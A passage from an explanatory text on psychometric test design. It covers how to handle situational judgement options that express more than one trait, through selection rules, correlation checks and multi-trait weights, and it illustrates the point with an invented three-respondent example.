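A good rule is to require that an option be rated clearly away from neutral on the intended trait, say by at least 1 point, and within 0.5 points of neutral on every other trait. Only the last two options pass. This is better than the simpler rule of keeping options whose ratings on the two traits are far apart. The simpler rule would correctly reject the first option, where the gap is only 0.2, but it would keep the second, which has a gap of 2.4 because it expresses low agreeableness as well as high conscientiousness.

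This rule can also make a test too narrow. Much conscientious behaviour at work involves other people, so a test that keeps only options that express one trait may measure little more than how often people check their own figures. A developer who wants to cover the whole trait has to accept some options that also express other traits.

Respondents' answers can then show whether the judges missed anything. When Lim and colleagues selected questionnaire items with simulated respondents, they calculated each item's correlation with its intended trait and the average size of its correlations with the other traits. That average can be low even when an item overlaps seriously with one unintended trait. An item that correlates .40 with one unintended trait and zero with three others has an average of .10, the same as an item that correlates .10 with all four. The size of the largest correlation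 with an unintended trait is a more useful warning.

### Giving an option several weights

Another solution is to keep the cross-loading options and give each one a weight for every trait it expresses. Finishing the colleague's report could add 1 point to conscientiousness and 1 to agreeableness. Telling him to stay could add 1 to conscientiousness and subtract 1 from agreeableness.

Suppose a test has ten items on which the conscientious response helps a colleague and ten on which it annoys a colleague. The other responses score zero.

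**Invented data: three respondents**

| | Helpful responses, weights (1, 1) | Annoying responses, weights (1, −1) | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 8 | 4 | 12 | +4 |
| Emil | 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Finn | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

On the ten helpful items alone, Dora would look twice as conscientious as Emil. The full test shows that they are equally conscientious and differ in agreeableness, and that Finn is more conscientious than either. Agreeableness raises one half of the conscientiousness score and lowers the other, so its effects cancel out. If the test was balanced in this way, an ordinary key that gave 1 point to every conscientious response would produce the same conscientiousness scores.

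Weights cannot separate the traits if every item mixes them in the same proportions. If all 20 items were about helping, each respondent would get equal points for both traits, and the developer could not tell why someone stayed late, whatever the weights. The developer needs some items in which a conscientious person has to disappoint somebody.

The weights can come from the judges' ratings, with 3 subtracted so that neutral counts as zero. In a few tests, the weights follow from the task itself. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) uses options with known rewards, which social situations lack, and a participant's traits determine how much each reward counts in the team's choice.

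The developer can also estimate the weights from data by giving each option in the nominal response model a separate slope for every trait. Each additional trait adds three slopes to a four-option item, so a 22-item test would have 132 parameters for one trait and 462 for six. The developer has to set some weights in advance, for example by including a few options that everyone agrees express only conscientiousness. Otherwise the model could fit the answers equally well with two other traits, such as a general wish to do the right thing and a preference for work over people.
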